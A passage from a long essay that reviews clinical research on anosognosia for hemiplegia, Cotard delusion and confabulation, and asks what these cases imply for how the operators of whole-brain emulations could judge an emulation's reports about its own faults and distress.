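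Other studies have found rates between 15% and 54% (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025, *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*). The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. Left-hemisphere strokes often damage speech, and interviews can miss unawareness in people who struggle to talk. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* lists four older studies in which between 4% and 23% of patients with left-hemisphere damage were unaware of their paralysis. When a later team used drawings of everyday actions and asked patients to rate how well they could perform those actions, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of unawareness.

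The unawareness can also be specific. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to estimate how many words they could produce in a minute, and their estimates were roughly normal whether or not they knew about their paralysis. No patient overrated their healthy right hand. Even if operators had checked an emulation's reports about its memory, eyesight and mood and found them all accurate, the emulation could still be completely wrong about something else.

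A paralysed arm is also a fairly obvious fault. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, found that patients were more often unaware of neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, than of paralysis. He thinks this is because the right hemisphere directs attention automatically, with little conscious involvement. If so, an emulation might be least likely to report faults in processes that normally run without awareness.

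### Why patients don't notice

The oldest explanation is that patients cannot feel the paralysed limb. Vocat and colleagues found that this matters, especially in combination with neglect. Three days after the stroke, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of limb position sense were at least partly unaware of their paralysis, compared with eight of the 16 with one of these problems and two of the 14 with neither. But eight patients with the worst possible score for limb position sense knew they were paralysed, so losing sensation is not enough to cause the unawareness.

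The comparator account explains why some patients go further and claim that the arm has just moved. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will feel like. It then compares this prediction with the signals from the arm. If damage stops the comparison, nothing contradicts the prediction, and the person believes the intended movement happened. *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (Berti, Garbarini and Pia, 2015) defends a version of this account. In 2005, Berti and other colleagues reported that the damage in unaware patients tended to include the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

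In 2008 the psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues tested the account by placing a lifelike rubber hand where four unaware and four aware patients would expect to see their paralysed left hand. The rubber hand moved in some trials and stayed still in others. Before each trial, the team told the patients to raise the hand themselves, told them that an experimenter would raise it, or gave them no reason to expect movement. The unaware patients were most likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had meant to move it themselves. The aware patients did not make this mistake. Since the motionless hand looked the same in all three conditions, poor eyesight or general confusion cannot easily explain why the unaware patients' answers varied with what they had been told.

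Other evidence also suggests that these patients intend to move. Beccherle and colleagues describe an experiment in which unaware patients tried to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. When people do this with two working hands, the lines start to bulge because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The patients' lines became oval too, although the paralysed hand drew nothing. *The physiology of motor delusions in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Gandola and Bottini, 2014) found that activity in brain regions that control movement came before patients' false belief that they had moved. Aware patients showed less of this activity.

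The American neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed almost the opposite, that patients form no intention to move, so there is no failed attempt for them to notice. Vocat and colleagues cite one case for this and one against. Both halves of the brain control the chest muscles, so they should tighten even when someone tries to move a paralysed arm. In one unaware patient they stayed slack, but in another they worked normally while the patient imagined using both arms, so different patients may well have different faults.

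If the comparator account is right, a patient who says "There, I've raised it" is wrong about the arm but still reveals what they were trying to do. Similarly, an emulation that says "I'm fine" could be reporting how its brain predicted it would feel.

The comparator account does not explain why someone would still deny their paralysis after days of being unable to walk to the bathroom. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, suspected that such patients have trouble changing their beliefs. They gave patients riddles with increasingly informative clues, and asked for a guess and a confidence rating after each one. Patients unaware of their paralysis were too confident early on and tended to keep their first guess even when a new clue contradicted it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain this, and everyone found the answer once the last clue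 gave it away. Because the riddles had nothing to do with paralysis, the difficulty seems to extend beyond movement. Anosognosia might then result from a false experience of moving combined with a failure to reject it, much as two-factor theorists propose for Cotard delusion.

However, the riddles don't explain why patients who score 3 still don't accept the evidence when a doctor points to their motionless arm, which is about as decisive a clue as anyone could give.

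Several faults may have to occur together. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared brain scans of 95 unaware and 79 aware patients, all with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed left arm. From the position of each patient's damage, they estimated which long-distance connections it had cut. Three systems stood out:

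- the premotor loop, which helps to monitor movements
- part of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself
- the ventral attention network, which picks out events that matter.

Damage to any one of these three systems could not fully explain the unawareness, and the statistical model that fitted best combined the cut connections with direct damage. The method infers the cut connections from a map of typical brains, so it may be wrong about individual patients, but the sample of 174 patients is large for this field. If the finding is right, operators who look for one broken "awareness" part in an emulation might find three systems that each seem only partly damaged.

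### Is the denial motivated?

In the 1950s the American doctors Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that patients deny their paralysis because the truth is unbearable. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* summarises their finding that people who were now unaware of their paralysis had used denial to cope with problems more often than people who were aware. However, relatives who had just watched someone deny an obvious paralysis might have remembered earlier denials more easily.

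Later studies did not find a distinctive personality, and Vocat and colleagues found no link with optimism or mood. They point out that people whose paralysis comes from nerve damage outside the brain almost never deny it, although they presumably have as much reason to. Some patients also deny one disability while admitting another, so someone might complain about back pain but insist that a paralysed arm works. It is hard to see why a defence against bad news would be so selective.

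*Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* makes the more modest claim that psychological defence is one cause among several. It cites fluctuating awareness, signs of hidden knowledge, and patients whose awareness changed after psychological treatment. This claim survives most of the objections. Perhaps only people with brain damage can deny something so obvious, but they are more likely to do so if they badly want it to be false.

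Operators would have reason to care which account is right. If unawareness protects the speaker, an emulation might be most likely to deny whatever would upset it most. If the unawareness comes from a broken comparison between prediction and feedback, what an emulation failed to report would depend on where the fault was, regardless of how upsetting the information was.

### Signs of hidden knowledge

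Implicit awareness is knowledge of a deficit that shows in people's behaviour or reaction times but not in what they say. Nardone, Ward and colleagues looked for it in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia* (2007) by showing paralysed patients words related to disability while the patients responded to something else. Patients who knew they were paralysed responded faster when such a word appeared, and patients who denied it responded more slowly. If the words had meant nothing special to the unaware patients, the words should not have changed how fast those patients responded.

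Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested 14 paralysed patients, half of whom were unaware of their paralysis. The patients heard sentences with the last word missing and had to hold back the obvious word and finish each sentence with one that made no sense. For example, a patient might hear "He couldn't lift the cup because his arm was..." and answer "purple". Compared with the aware patients, the unaware patients were especially slow on sentences about disability, more so than on other unpleasant sentences. Yet when the researchers asked how far the same sentences applied to them, the unaware patients said that those about disability did not.

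Six of the seven unaware patients showed this pattern. The exception had more damage to the brain's outer layer, mostly in the frontal lobes. Some people who deny their paralysis may therefore have no hidden knowledge of it, or none that this test can detect.

In a statement from King's College London, Fotopoulou said that the findings bear on how people could forget failed movements "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously". Both experiments allow a less dramatic reading. Doctors and relatives had probably been telling these patients for days that they were paralysed. That alone could have made the word "paralysed" emotionally charged, as "thief" might be for someone repeatedly and falsely accused of theft. A slow reaction shows that the topic matters to the patient, who may still not know that they are paralysed.

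Behaviour that fits the paralysis is harder to explain in this way. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) quotes Bisiach's observation that patients who deny their paralysis don't usually object to staying in bed. Other patients reveal that they know about the paralysis by how they handle objects. Someone with two good hands lifts a tray by its ends, while someone who knows that one hand is useless puts the other under the middle. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) examined whether trying to perform an action brought out knowledge that 12 paralysed patients did not express in words. Beccherle and colleagues report that in a longer set of tests, later given to 131 stroke patients, what patients said about their paralysis and what they showed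 in their actions were separate factors.

Patients also sometimes choose as if they know about their impairment. In the errand choice test, they look at drawings of two tasks, such as combing their hair and folding a sheet of paper, and say which would be easier for them now. About 21% of the patients in one study overrated themselves on a questionnaire about their abilities but chose sensibly on this test. Another 6% did the reverse. The choice test may simply be easier to pass, but the second group shows that behaviour and choices are not always more accurate than self-ratings. Vocat and colleagues also mention patients who admit that they are paralysed and then act as if they were not.

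The strongest evidence against hidden knowledge comes from experiments that Ramachandran published in 1995, in which patients could win a small prize for a one-handed task or a larger prize for a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace. Paralysed patients who knew about their condition chose the one-handed task. Those who were unaware of it chose the shoelace, failed, and chose it again when he repeated the offer. If they knew at some level that they had only one working hand, that knowledge did not guide their choice, even when it would have won them a prize.

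The wording of a question can also change the answer. Researchers led by Anthony Marcel asked patients how well they could tie a knot in their present state, and then how well the examiner could do it if he were in the same state. Some patients rated themselves highly but gave the examiner a lower score. They apparently understood how the condition would affect someone else, but not that it affected them.

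Philosophers disagree about whether anosognosia can involve believing two contradictory things at once. Neil Levy has argued that it can, and Porcher disputes this in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* The question may not matter much to the operators of an emulation, because a hidden state too weak to count as a belief could still reveal a fault if they could detect it. But they would need more evidence than a slow reaction to conclude that an emulation secretly wants to stop despite saying it is content.

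### What patients admit when the denial lifts

In some patients the denial disappears for a while, and they can then be asked about it directly. One way to cause this is to run cold water into the left ear, which stimulates the balance system and, through it, parts of the right hemisphere. Stefano Cappa and colleagues reported in 1987 that this could temporarily relieve both neglect and anosognosia. In 1991 Bisiach and two colleagues used it on a woman with a delusion about her paralysed left arm, and the delusion briefly disappeared.

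Ramachandran's 1995 paper describes a woman who had been denying her paralysis. After the cold water, she said that her left arm was paralysed and had been for several days. Hours later she was denying it again. When someone asked what she had told the doctor, she remembered saying that her arms were fine.

Her answer of "several days" suggests that she had some record of the previous days that she could not use while she was denying the paralysis. If the water had only made her notice the arm at that moment, she might have said that it had just stopped working. But she also knew that she was in hospital, and could have inferred from that how long the arm had been paralysed. Cold water may also give patients new evidence of the paralysis, as well as releasing memories, because Bottini and colleagues note that it temporarily restored feeling in some patients' numb limbs.

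A fake injection has a similar effect. In 1996, Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran gave a patient an injection of salt water and told her it would briefly paralyse her left arm. She then agreed that the arm would not move. When they repeated this with her healthy right arm, she said that it did move, so she was not just repeating what they had told her. Supporters of motivated denial can say that the injection gave her a harmless explanation for something she had been afraid to admit. Alternatively, a doctor's confident prediction may have been the first suggestion strong enough to challenge her own belief about the arm.

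Electrical stimulation produced a narrower change in one patient. Bottini and colleagues report that a weak current over the right premotor cortex made the patient acknowledge the paralysis, but only when the patient tried to move with open eyes. The patient still denied it when their eyes were closed or they weren't trying to move. The current seems to have helped the patient use visible evidence, and there is no sign that it released an older memory.

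In 2009 Fotopoulou and three colleagues showed a woman with severe anosognosia a video of herself failing to move her left arm. As soon as it ended, she said that she had not been realistic about her left side. She explained that the video had changed her mind and that she had not realised how she looked. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) describes her recovery from anosognosia as total and permanent. The team later adapted the method for two more patients, whose awareness also improved.

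The video is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the cold water. It showed the woman her body from the outside, after she had stopped trying to move. She concluded that she was paralysed, but she need not have known this before. All these reversals come from single patients or very small groups, and most people recover from anosognosia without treatment. An instant change after a video is unlikely to be a coincidence, but doctors may not have published the cases in which the video failed.

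By analogy, an emulation's operators might briefly change one of its settings and find that it admits to something it has been denying. They should record the admission, since the emulation might later deny having made it. They would also have to work out whether the change had revealed an existing state or created a new one. Anyone can check that a human patient's arm is paralysed before, during and after the cold water, but if the emulation admitted to misery, the operators might have no comparable way to check whether it had been miserable the day before.

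### The request that never comes

An emulation that is unaware of its fault might never ask to stop, even if it has good reasons to. Many of Vocat and colleagues' patients did not call for help during a stroke. *Another perspective on anosognosia* notes that unaware patients in hospital often refuse treatment or do not take part in therapy. Nurses in the 2010 study rated unaware patients as less worried, more passive and less interested in their care than other patients. Someone who judged the patients only by how much they complained would have thought that some of those who most needed help were doing well.

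An emulation's silence would still be some evidence that it was well. Suppose its operators think there is a 50% chance that it has a serious fault, and that a faulty emulation always complains unless it is unaware of the fault. If 32% of faulty emulations are unaware, as with paralysis in the first days after a stroke, silence lowers the chance of a fault to 24%. If only 5% are unaware, as after six months, silence lowers it to about 5%. The rates for paralysis are only a stand-in, but they suggest that silence is much weaker evidence at first than later.

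The later figure might never apply to an emulation. Patients recover over weeks, as their brains heal and they run into the consequences of their paralysis. If operators kept restarting an emulation from the original scan, it would lose any recovery each time. Even if they let it run, its damage might not heal unless someone repaired it.

Indifference could also keep an emulation from asking to stop. Three days after the stroke, 44% of Vocat and colleagues' patients showed a lack of concern about their paralysis, and some people who are unconcerned in this way know that they are paralysed. An emulation might calmly give an accurate list of its faults and ask for nothing. If it had lost the capacity to care, its calm would not show that the original person would have accepted its situation.

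Anosognosia shows that people can be unaware of a serious disability, so an emulation could plausibly have a fault that it would object to if it knew. This does not show that someone can be in agony and sincerely say that they feel fine, because agony is a feeling, unlike a paralysed arm, and many people would doubt that anyone can be in agony without noticing. The slow reactions in the word experiments suggest that something about the paralysis troubles unaware patients, but they don't show how much, or whether it feels like anything.

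Operators could look for a missing stop request by asking about specific faults. Beccherle and colleagues note that even patients who know about their paralysis may not mention it, because pain or another problem seems more important. A general "How are you?" might miss a fault that the emulation would describe if someone asked about it. Asking the same questions every day is risky because patients can learn which answers the examiner expects. An emulation that began to say "My left arm is paralysed" after its operators had corrected it 20 times might have become aware of the paralysis, or might only have learned the expected answer.

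They could also ask it to do things. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients with emergent awareness, who realise that they cannot do something only when they try. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* warns of the safety risks. A patient who gets out of bed and finds that he can't walk may break a hip. An emulation could try the same thing in a simulated room where a fall would do no damage, though it might still hurt.

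A request may also hide the fault that prompted it. Langer and Bogousslavsky repeat a story from a letter by the Roman philosopher Seneca about a woman in his household who had gone blind and did not know it. She kept asking her attendant to take her somewhere else, saying the house was dark. An emulation that lost its sight might ask for a brighter room, and one in constant discomfort might ask for a different body, quieter surroundings or new operators. If it kept asking after its operators had granted the request, they would have reason to look for a fault in the emulation itself.

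## Whether false statements come with real distress

Patients who deny a paralysis often seem untroubled, but most recorded patients who say they are dead or have no organs are suffering. Huarcaya-Victoria and colleagues report that in Berrios and Luque's review of 100 Cotard cases, 89% of patients had symptoms of depression, 65% were anxious and 63% felt guilty. The review also found that 55% believed they were immortal, which to someone in constant anguish would mean the anguish could never end.

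### Cotard patients who are not depressed

Berrios and Luque also looked for symptoms that tend to occur together, and found three clusters. The first was psychotic depression. The second, which they called Cotard type I, consisted of delusions about the body and existence, without depression. The third, Cotard type II, combined anxiety, hallucinated voices, belief in immortality and suicidal behaviour. Some patients with type II may have wanted to die because they thought they would live forever, but the clustering doesn't show which symptoms caused the others.

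Type I patients would be the best evidence that someone can say "I am dead" without distress, but a patient can be distressed without being depressed. Huarcaya-Victoria and colleagues classified their patient, the man in Lima who said his brain was paralysed, as type I because they saw no depressive symptoms. Yet he thought people wanted to kill him, felt guilty about his "great sins", and said he wanted to die to end his suffering.

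*Cotard Syndrome in Neurological and Psychiatric Patients* (Ramirez-Bermudez, Aguilar-Venegas and colleagues, 2010) describes a better candidate, an 18-year-old woman who probably had viral encephalitis. After the worst of the illness had passed, she said, "I do not feel my body from the inside," and that she had no heart. Several times she believed that she did not exist because she could not feel herself. Her doctors found no signs of depression, but they also noted alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, so her not complaining of misery is weak evidence that she felt none.

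The abstract of *A Rare Case of Cotard's Delusion* (Senthil Kumar, Silverstein and colleagues, July 2026) describes a man who seemed euphoric about being dead, which the paper's account of his hospital stay doesn't support. The man, who was in his 40s and had schizophrenia, was depressed on the first day and denied any euphoria. He was anxious on the second day, and on the third he said he did not feel safe because someone had poisoned him before. He became more cheerful only on the fourth day, when the delusion was already weakening. He had also expressed the same beliefs during two earlier episodes of severe depression. The most convincing case of a patient who was happy to be dead is still Ms A, who took too much valaciclovir and then danced and said she was in Heaven.

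### The patients doctors write about

The 89% figure probably overstates how often the delusion comes with depression, because Berrios and Luque could count only patients whom a doctor had seen and written about. Suppose that only 30% of people who believe they are dead are distressed, but that a distressed person is 18 times as likely as a calm one to appear in a published case. For every 1,000 people with the delusion, the ratio of distressed to calm people in published cases would be 300 × 18 = 5,400 to 700, so distressed people would make up 5,400 ÷ 6,100, or 89%, of those cases.

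A difference as large as 18 times is hard to believe, because even a calm man who thinks he has no stomach may stop eating, and then his family will call a doctor. But there is another source of bias, because Cotard presented the condition as a severe form of anxious melancholia, and later doctors may have been slow to diagnose it in patients who were neither anxious nor melancholic.

Reviewing all the patients in one place can reduce the problem. Ramirez-Bermudez and colleagues reviewed 1,321 inpatients with mental or behavioural disturbances at Mexico's national neurology institute. Four had Cotard delusion, and three of those had psychotic depression. This agrees with Berrios and Luque, but four patients are very few, and the study covered only inpatients.

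Dihingia, Bhuyan and colleagues (2023), in *Cotard's Delusion and Its Relation With Different Psychiatric Diagnoses*, report a different mix from a hospital in Assam, India. They placed only two of seven patients in the psychotic depression group and four in type I. Even so, one woman with a diagnosis of delusional disorder, who believed her stomach had vanished, scored in the range for moderate depression on a standard questionnaire.

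A human who says "I am dead" is probably distressed, and it is uncertain how likely this is. But the vast majority of people with major depression never develop Cotard delusion, as Ramirez-Bermudez and colleagues point out, so operators could not conclude that an emulation was well just because it had never claimed to be dead.

### Starvation, self-harm and the wish to die

Patients' behaviour can also mislead an observer about how they feel. Six of Dihingia and colleagues' seven patients starved themselves, which the team attribute to the belief that their organs did not exist. Refusing food does not necessarily express a wish to die, since a patient who believes she has no stomach has a reason not to eat, whatever her mood.

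*Co-presentation of Cotard's Syndrome and Autohemophagia* describes a woman who refused all food and fluids because she was convinced she had no internal organs. She also compulsively swallowed her own blood, and her doctors suspected she did this to reassure herself that she had a body. If they were right, she was trying to keep feeling that she existed while refusing the food and fluids she needed to live.

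Self-injury can have equally unexpected reasons. Bott and colleagues mention a woman with schizophrenia and Cotard delusion who injured her nose in what she regarded as cosmetic surgery. Their own patient, Mr C, repeatedly hurt himself to get rid of demons he thought were corroding his insides. He was clearly suffering, and his belief about the demons seems to have been part of the reason.

Some patients say they want to die because of something they falsely believe. Dihingia and colleagues describe a 30-year-old man with schizophrenia and an intellectual disability who said that someone had taken both his kidneys and that he wished to die because he had none. If he meant this literally, convincing him that he had kidneys should have removed the wish.

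Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe a very different case, that of an 88-year-old man in Hungary. His wife had moved to another city to live with their daughter, who could not house him as well. After 14 months apart, the couple spent their 50th wedding anniversary in different places. He argued with his daughter on the phone and then could not reach her. He felt that he was only a burden to his family, and he took an overdose.

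Six days later, in hospital, he became delirious. He said he was dead and in the morgue, and that he no longer had any bones because someone had cremated them. He remembered the overdose but insisted it was not what had killed him. The delusion continued during relatively lucid periods, so Flach and colleagues think delirium alone does not explain it.

This man wanted to die before he believed he was already dead, and loneliness and depression explain the wish far better than the belief does. A doctor who met him only after he became delirious might have assumed that the belief caused the wish.

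### What goes away first

If a patient's distress and false claims have the same source, one might expect both to fade with treatment, as they did in the Hungarian case. After two weeks on a psychiatric ward, the man's delusion had gone and his score on a 60-point depression scale had fallen from 45 to 19. Two months later he had no suicidal thoughts and called the overdose a mistake.

His doctors had given him an antipsychotic, an antidepressant and psychotherapy, helped him sleep, treated his physical illnesses and kept in regular contact with his family. With so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell whether his mood improved because the delusion went, or the reverse. Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) raises the same difficulty. Ramirez-Bermudez and colleagues' oldest patient, a 78-year-old physician who had refused admission because he was "already dead", recovered from both the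 depression and the delusion after eight sessions.

Patients who recover unevenly are more informative. One, a 59-year-old woman described in *Cotard's syndrome* (Moschopoulos, Kaprinis and Nimatoudis, 2016), had been ill for about two years and had tried to kill herself. Another, a 48-year-old musician in the Mexican study, said that nothing existed, including himself, and that he was scared.

| Patient | False claims after treatment or with time | Distress after treatment or with time |
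|---|---|---|
| Miss X | As firm as ever | Anxiety much reduced |
| Woman, 59 | Weaker but still present | Mood better, suicidal thoughts gone |
| Musician, 48 | Gone | Mood normal, but some anxiety and guilt left |
| Man, 88 | Gone | Much reduced |

The musician had felt anxious, sad and guilty before he began to deny that things existed, and some of the anxiety and guilt remained after the denial ended. By then he was working half-time and singing again, so his suffering was no longer severe. The two women, by contrast, kept making false claims after much of their distress had lifted. Together, these cases suggest that the claims and the distress are partly independent, so a change in one is an unreliable guide to the other.

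Recovery can also make it easier for patients to say how they feel. A 55-year-old restaurant owner in the Mexican study insisted that a doctor had taken out his eyes and his heart. He admitted to severe depression only after ECT improved his mood. An emulation might likewise give its operators a fairly useful account of its misery only after they began to relieve it.

### Mood in people who deny a paralysis

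People with anosognosia usually report less unhappiness than other stroke patients. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) tested whether making such patients feel worse would change what they said about their paralysis. The main experiment compared two groups of eight patients with right-hemisphere strokes, one group unaware of their paralysis and the other aware of it. The team later excluded one of the aware patients as an outlier.

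1. The patient answered seven questions about movement, such as "Can you tie a knot?", and tried some of the actions. The team scored the answers from 0 (fully aware) to 7 (fully unaware).
2. The patient completed sentences with the obvious last word, which is easy, while the experimenter gave praise such as "Excellent work".
3. The patient answered a second version of the seven questions and rated their own mood from 0 to 5.
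4. After half an hour, the patient answered the questions again and then completed sentences with words that made no sense. This is much harder, and the experimenter made comments such as "You are not performing very well".
5. The patient answered the questions and rated their mood one last time.

After the criticism, the unaware patients' scores improved by about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the aware patients. Praise had no such effect. One woman had insisted that she had raised her left arm and clapped her hands. After the criticism she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." The sentences had nothing to do with arms, so the criticism gave her no new information about her paralysis.

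Because praise always came first, the patients might have become more aware as the session went on. To check this, Besharati and colleagues criticised two further patients first and praised them afterwards, and both also improved only after the criticism. But when the team retested the main group one to three days later, their awareness was no better than before the experiment.

The mood ratings show that unaware patients can feel bad. Both groups were less happy after the criticism than after the praise, with no significant difference in the size of the drop. But the unaware patients rated themselves as happier overall (3.4 compared with 2.6) and scored lower on a depression questionnaire. Besharati and colleagues suggest that these patients tend to report less negative emotion, rather than feel less of it. A simpler possibility is that they felt better because they did not know they were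 paralysed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both measures depend on what patients say.

The findings also fit poorly with the theory that patients deny their paralysis to protect themselves. If denial were a defence, we might expect criticism to strengthen it. Supporters could answer that the criticism overcame the defence, but Besharati and colleagues point out that a theory that fits either result doesn't predict much.

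Other studies give a less consistent picture of these patients' moods. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite one that found depression equally common in patients with and without anosognosia. Beccherle and colleagues note that people with left-hemisphere damage often react to their condition with despair, while those with right-hemisphere damage tend to seem indifferent or even joke about it. Since anosognosia mostly follows right-hemisphere damage, some of the patients' calm may come from the location of the stroke rather than from being unaware.

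### When awareness returns

Learning the truth about a disability can be very upsetting. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, describes a man who became more aware of his paralysis after therapists showed him videos of himself. The discovery distressed him so much that after several sessions he tried to avoid more. Gainotti also cites a 2025 study in which people with severe brain injuries could become anxious or depressed after regaining awareness of their disabilities.

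Besharati and colleagues mention similar observations from psychotherapy. When therapists talked with unaware patients about loss, even loss that seemed unrelated to the stroke, some briefly became both depressed and aware of their paralysis.

This sadness may have been entirely new, since anyone who found out that they were paralysed would be upset. It therefore doesn't prove that the patients had been suffering all along and could not say so. Some patients who seem indifferent to their paralysis get disproportionately exasperated by trivial disappointments, which is a slightly better sign of earlier suffering. An emulation that said it was fine but became furious over small delays might have a similar problem, or it might just be impatient.

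### Pleasant and unpleasant confabulations

The feelings that go with confabulation are harder to study, because a person can tell a happy confabulated story while feeling unhappy. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that confabulations tend to be positively biased, and suggested that patients' wishes influence what they recall. If this is generally true, an emulation that confabulated would tend to make its past sound better than it was, so operators would have more reason to think that something bad lay behind a claim to have been tortured.

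Schnider's group doubts that the bias extends to patients who act on their confabulations. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues point out in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) that these patients mostly try to keep business appointments or look after their families, which is not obviously wishful. Dalla Barba and La Corte likewise found that most confabulations are about ordinary habits.

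To test the idea, Liverani and colleagues gave 19 healthy volunteers a version of the two-run picture task with 240 photographs, half neutral and half pleasant. They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, because the reality filter produces a characteristic signal over the front of the head. In the second run, which depends on the filter, the signal was equally strong for both kinds of picture, so the filter does not seem to treat pleasant memories differently.

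This result does not refute Fotopoulou's finding. The volunteers had healthy brains and did not confabulate, and none of the pictures were unpleasant. The two findings are also compatible, because a person's wishes might influence what comes to mind and a broken filter might then let all of it through.

Any positive bias could only be a tendency. The former office worker confabulated that his wife was drugging him and his sister was stealing from him, which nobody would wish for. The woman with the suitcase was wrong about her hungry little boy, but her worry seems to have been real. An emulation that falsely remembered leaving a child alone could be as frightened as if it had done so.

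The English musician Clive Wearing made untrue statements that fitted a bad experience. In 1985 an infection damaged his brain and left him unable to remember anything for more than a few seconds. According to Oliver Sacks's essay *The Abyss* (The New Yorker, 2007), Wearing kept insisting that he had only just woken up and had seen and heard nothing until then, and he would say, "It's like being dead."

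Wearing had been seeing and hearing the whole time, and could hold a conversation. But he remembered none of it, so his life up to that moment seemed blank to him, and in the early years this caused him great anguish. Suppose an emulation with the same fault said that it had seen nothing since the scan. Its operators could see from the logs that its visual system had been working for weeks. They would be right to conclude that the statement was false, but badly wrong to conclude that the emulation had nothing to complain about.

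### Three ways a false statement can relate to distress

The cases above suggest three causal patterns, which differ in what would happen if someone corrected only the false belief.

| Pattern | Closest human example | If operators correct only the belief |
|---|---|---|
| One fault causes both the distress and the statement | The 88-year-old man, whose depression probably contributed to the delusion | The statement stops, but the distress continues |
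| The false belief causes the distress | The man who wished to die because he had no kidneys | The statement stops, and the distress fades |
| The statement comes without distress | Ms A, who was delighted to be in Heaven | The statement stops, and there was no distress to relieve |

These patterns can mix. Miss X's wish to die apparently came before her delusion, but believing she would exist forever may well have made her anguish worse, and losing that belief might have brought some relief. Wearing fits the table only loosely. His amnesia made him believe he had just woken up, and the belief seems to have distressed him, but he forgot any correction within seconds.

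Doctors have rarely been able to test these predictions, because drugs and ECT act on mood and belief together. Even the conversations that may have changed Mr C's mind coincided with new medication. The use of video in anosognosia comes closest to separating the two, because it can change a belief without any drug. In the man Gainotti describes, correcting the belief produced severe distress.

His case shows that the last row of the table needs a qualification. Correcting a belief that causes no distress is harmless only if the truth is bearable. An emulation might contentedly believe that it was at home and that its wife would be back from work soon. If its operators explained that it was a copy of a dead man and that his wife had died too, they would correct its beliefs but make it much worse off.

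### Repairing the sentence

Unlike doctors, the operators of an emulation might be able to change one belief directly. This would give them the test that medicine lacks, but it would also let them remove the evidence of a problem without solving it.

Suppose that a fault in an emulation fills it with dread and also cuts it off from the normal feeling of its own body. It concludes that it is dead and asks to be stopped. The operators find and repair the part of the network that failed to reject this conclusion. The emulation now agrees that it is alive, but the repair would not have reduced its dread.

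With luck, the emulation would then say, "I know I'm alive, but I feel terrible," which would give its operators a clearer description to work from. But if it had the same difficulty describing feelings as the 18-year-old with encephalitis, "I am dead" might have been its only way of expressing the dread. In that case, it would be silent after the repair, and the operators could easily mistake its silence for recovery. A cruder repair that only blocked the words "switch me off" would be even riskier, because the emulation might still want to stop and have no way of asking.

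If operators suspect that one fault is causing both the distress and the statement, they should probably look for the source of the distress before they alter the belief. Until they find it, the statement is at least a reminder that something may be wrong. But if the belief itself torments the emulation, as the belief that his kidneys were missing seems to have tormented the man in Assam, leaving it in place prolongs the suffering. Pausing the emulation during the investigation would avoid this, as long as it experiences nothing while paused.

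## Whether the syndromes carry over to emulations

An operator can only repair a Cotard-like fault if emulations can have one. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that they could have any mental disorder a person can. They start from three premises:

1. Everything the mind does is the work of the brain.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders.
3. An emulation, by definition, reproduces the functions of the brain it copies.

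It follows that an emulation is prone to them too. The evidence cited for the second premise is a survey in which 21% of American adults had experienced mental illness in 2020. In a conference abstract in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Clarke (2025) similarly argues that a computer simulating a whole brain would really be conscious and could therefore be mentally ill, which suggests that mental illness has more to do with how a system processes information than with brain tissue.

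The third premise is a problem for faulty emulations, because an emulation that reproduced every function of a healthy brain would have no faults. Krzanowski and Krzanowski also exclude partial emulations, and they ignore copies of already disordered brains because those would obviously reproduce the disorder. Their argument therefore covers a perfect copy of a healthy person, who might later become depressed like anyone else. Whether a badly built emulation would resemble a Cotard patient depends instead on its builders' mistakes, a source of disorder that Krzanowski and Krzanowski leave undeveloped.

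### What modelling errors might do

Linssen and Koene describe several errors that builders might make, or accept to save money. One is missing synapses, whose effect on memory could look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Builders could run the tracing software longer, but each extra hour would improve the reconstruction less than the one before.

Another error is false synchrony. A computer moves a simulated brain forward in small steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments fire together. In a simple simulator with one-millisecond steps, for instance, a neuron due to fire at 10.2 milliseconds and another due at 10.8 might both fire at 11. The false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving the step typically doubles the computation. In living brains, abnormally synchronised firing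 is typical of epileptic seizures. Nobody knows whether false synchrony would cause anything like a seizure in an emulation.

Builders might also leave out some of the brain's chemical signalling, which involves dozens of substances. Linssen and Koene mention a common gene variant that affects how the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine and is associated with better working memory. If such a small chemical difference matters, leaving out a whole signalling system could have a large effect. Schnider's finding that L-dopa made healthy volunteers worse at reality filtering also suggests that chemical changes matter.

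Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations of different quality at different prices. They suggest that the cheap ones could be prone to mental disorders, including new kinds "not found in nature". They give no examples, but if they are right, a cheap emulation might make false statements that fit no pattern a neurologist would recognise. They also suggest that running an emulation at low fidelity for a long time could damage it, so statements that were reliable at first might become unreliable later.

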